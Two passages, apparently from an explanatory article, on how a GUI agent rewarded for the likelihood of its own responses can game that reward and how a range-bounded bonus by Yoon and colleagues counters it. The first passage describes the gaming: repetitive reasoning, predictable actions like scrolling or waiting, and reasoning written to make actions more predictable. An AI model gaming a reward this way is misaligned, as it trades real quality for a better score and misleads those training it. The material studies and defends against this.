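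A GUI agent that is rewarded for the likelihood of its own responses could raise the average by repeating itself in its reasoning, or by favouring predictable actions such as scrolling and waiting. It can't add repetition to recorded responses, because their text is fixed. But if the agent writes its own reasoning before a recorded action is scored, it can still learn to write reasoning that makes the action more predictable.

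The correction by Yoon and colleagues gives the bonus only to responses whose likelihood falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. A response below the range gets no bonus, and one above it gets no reward at all, even if it satisfies every constraint. Removing the upper limit raised average log-likelihood from −1.42 to −1.21 but lowered rated quality from 4.01 to 3.51.
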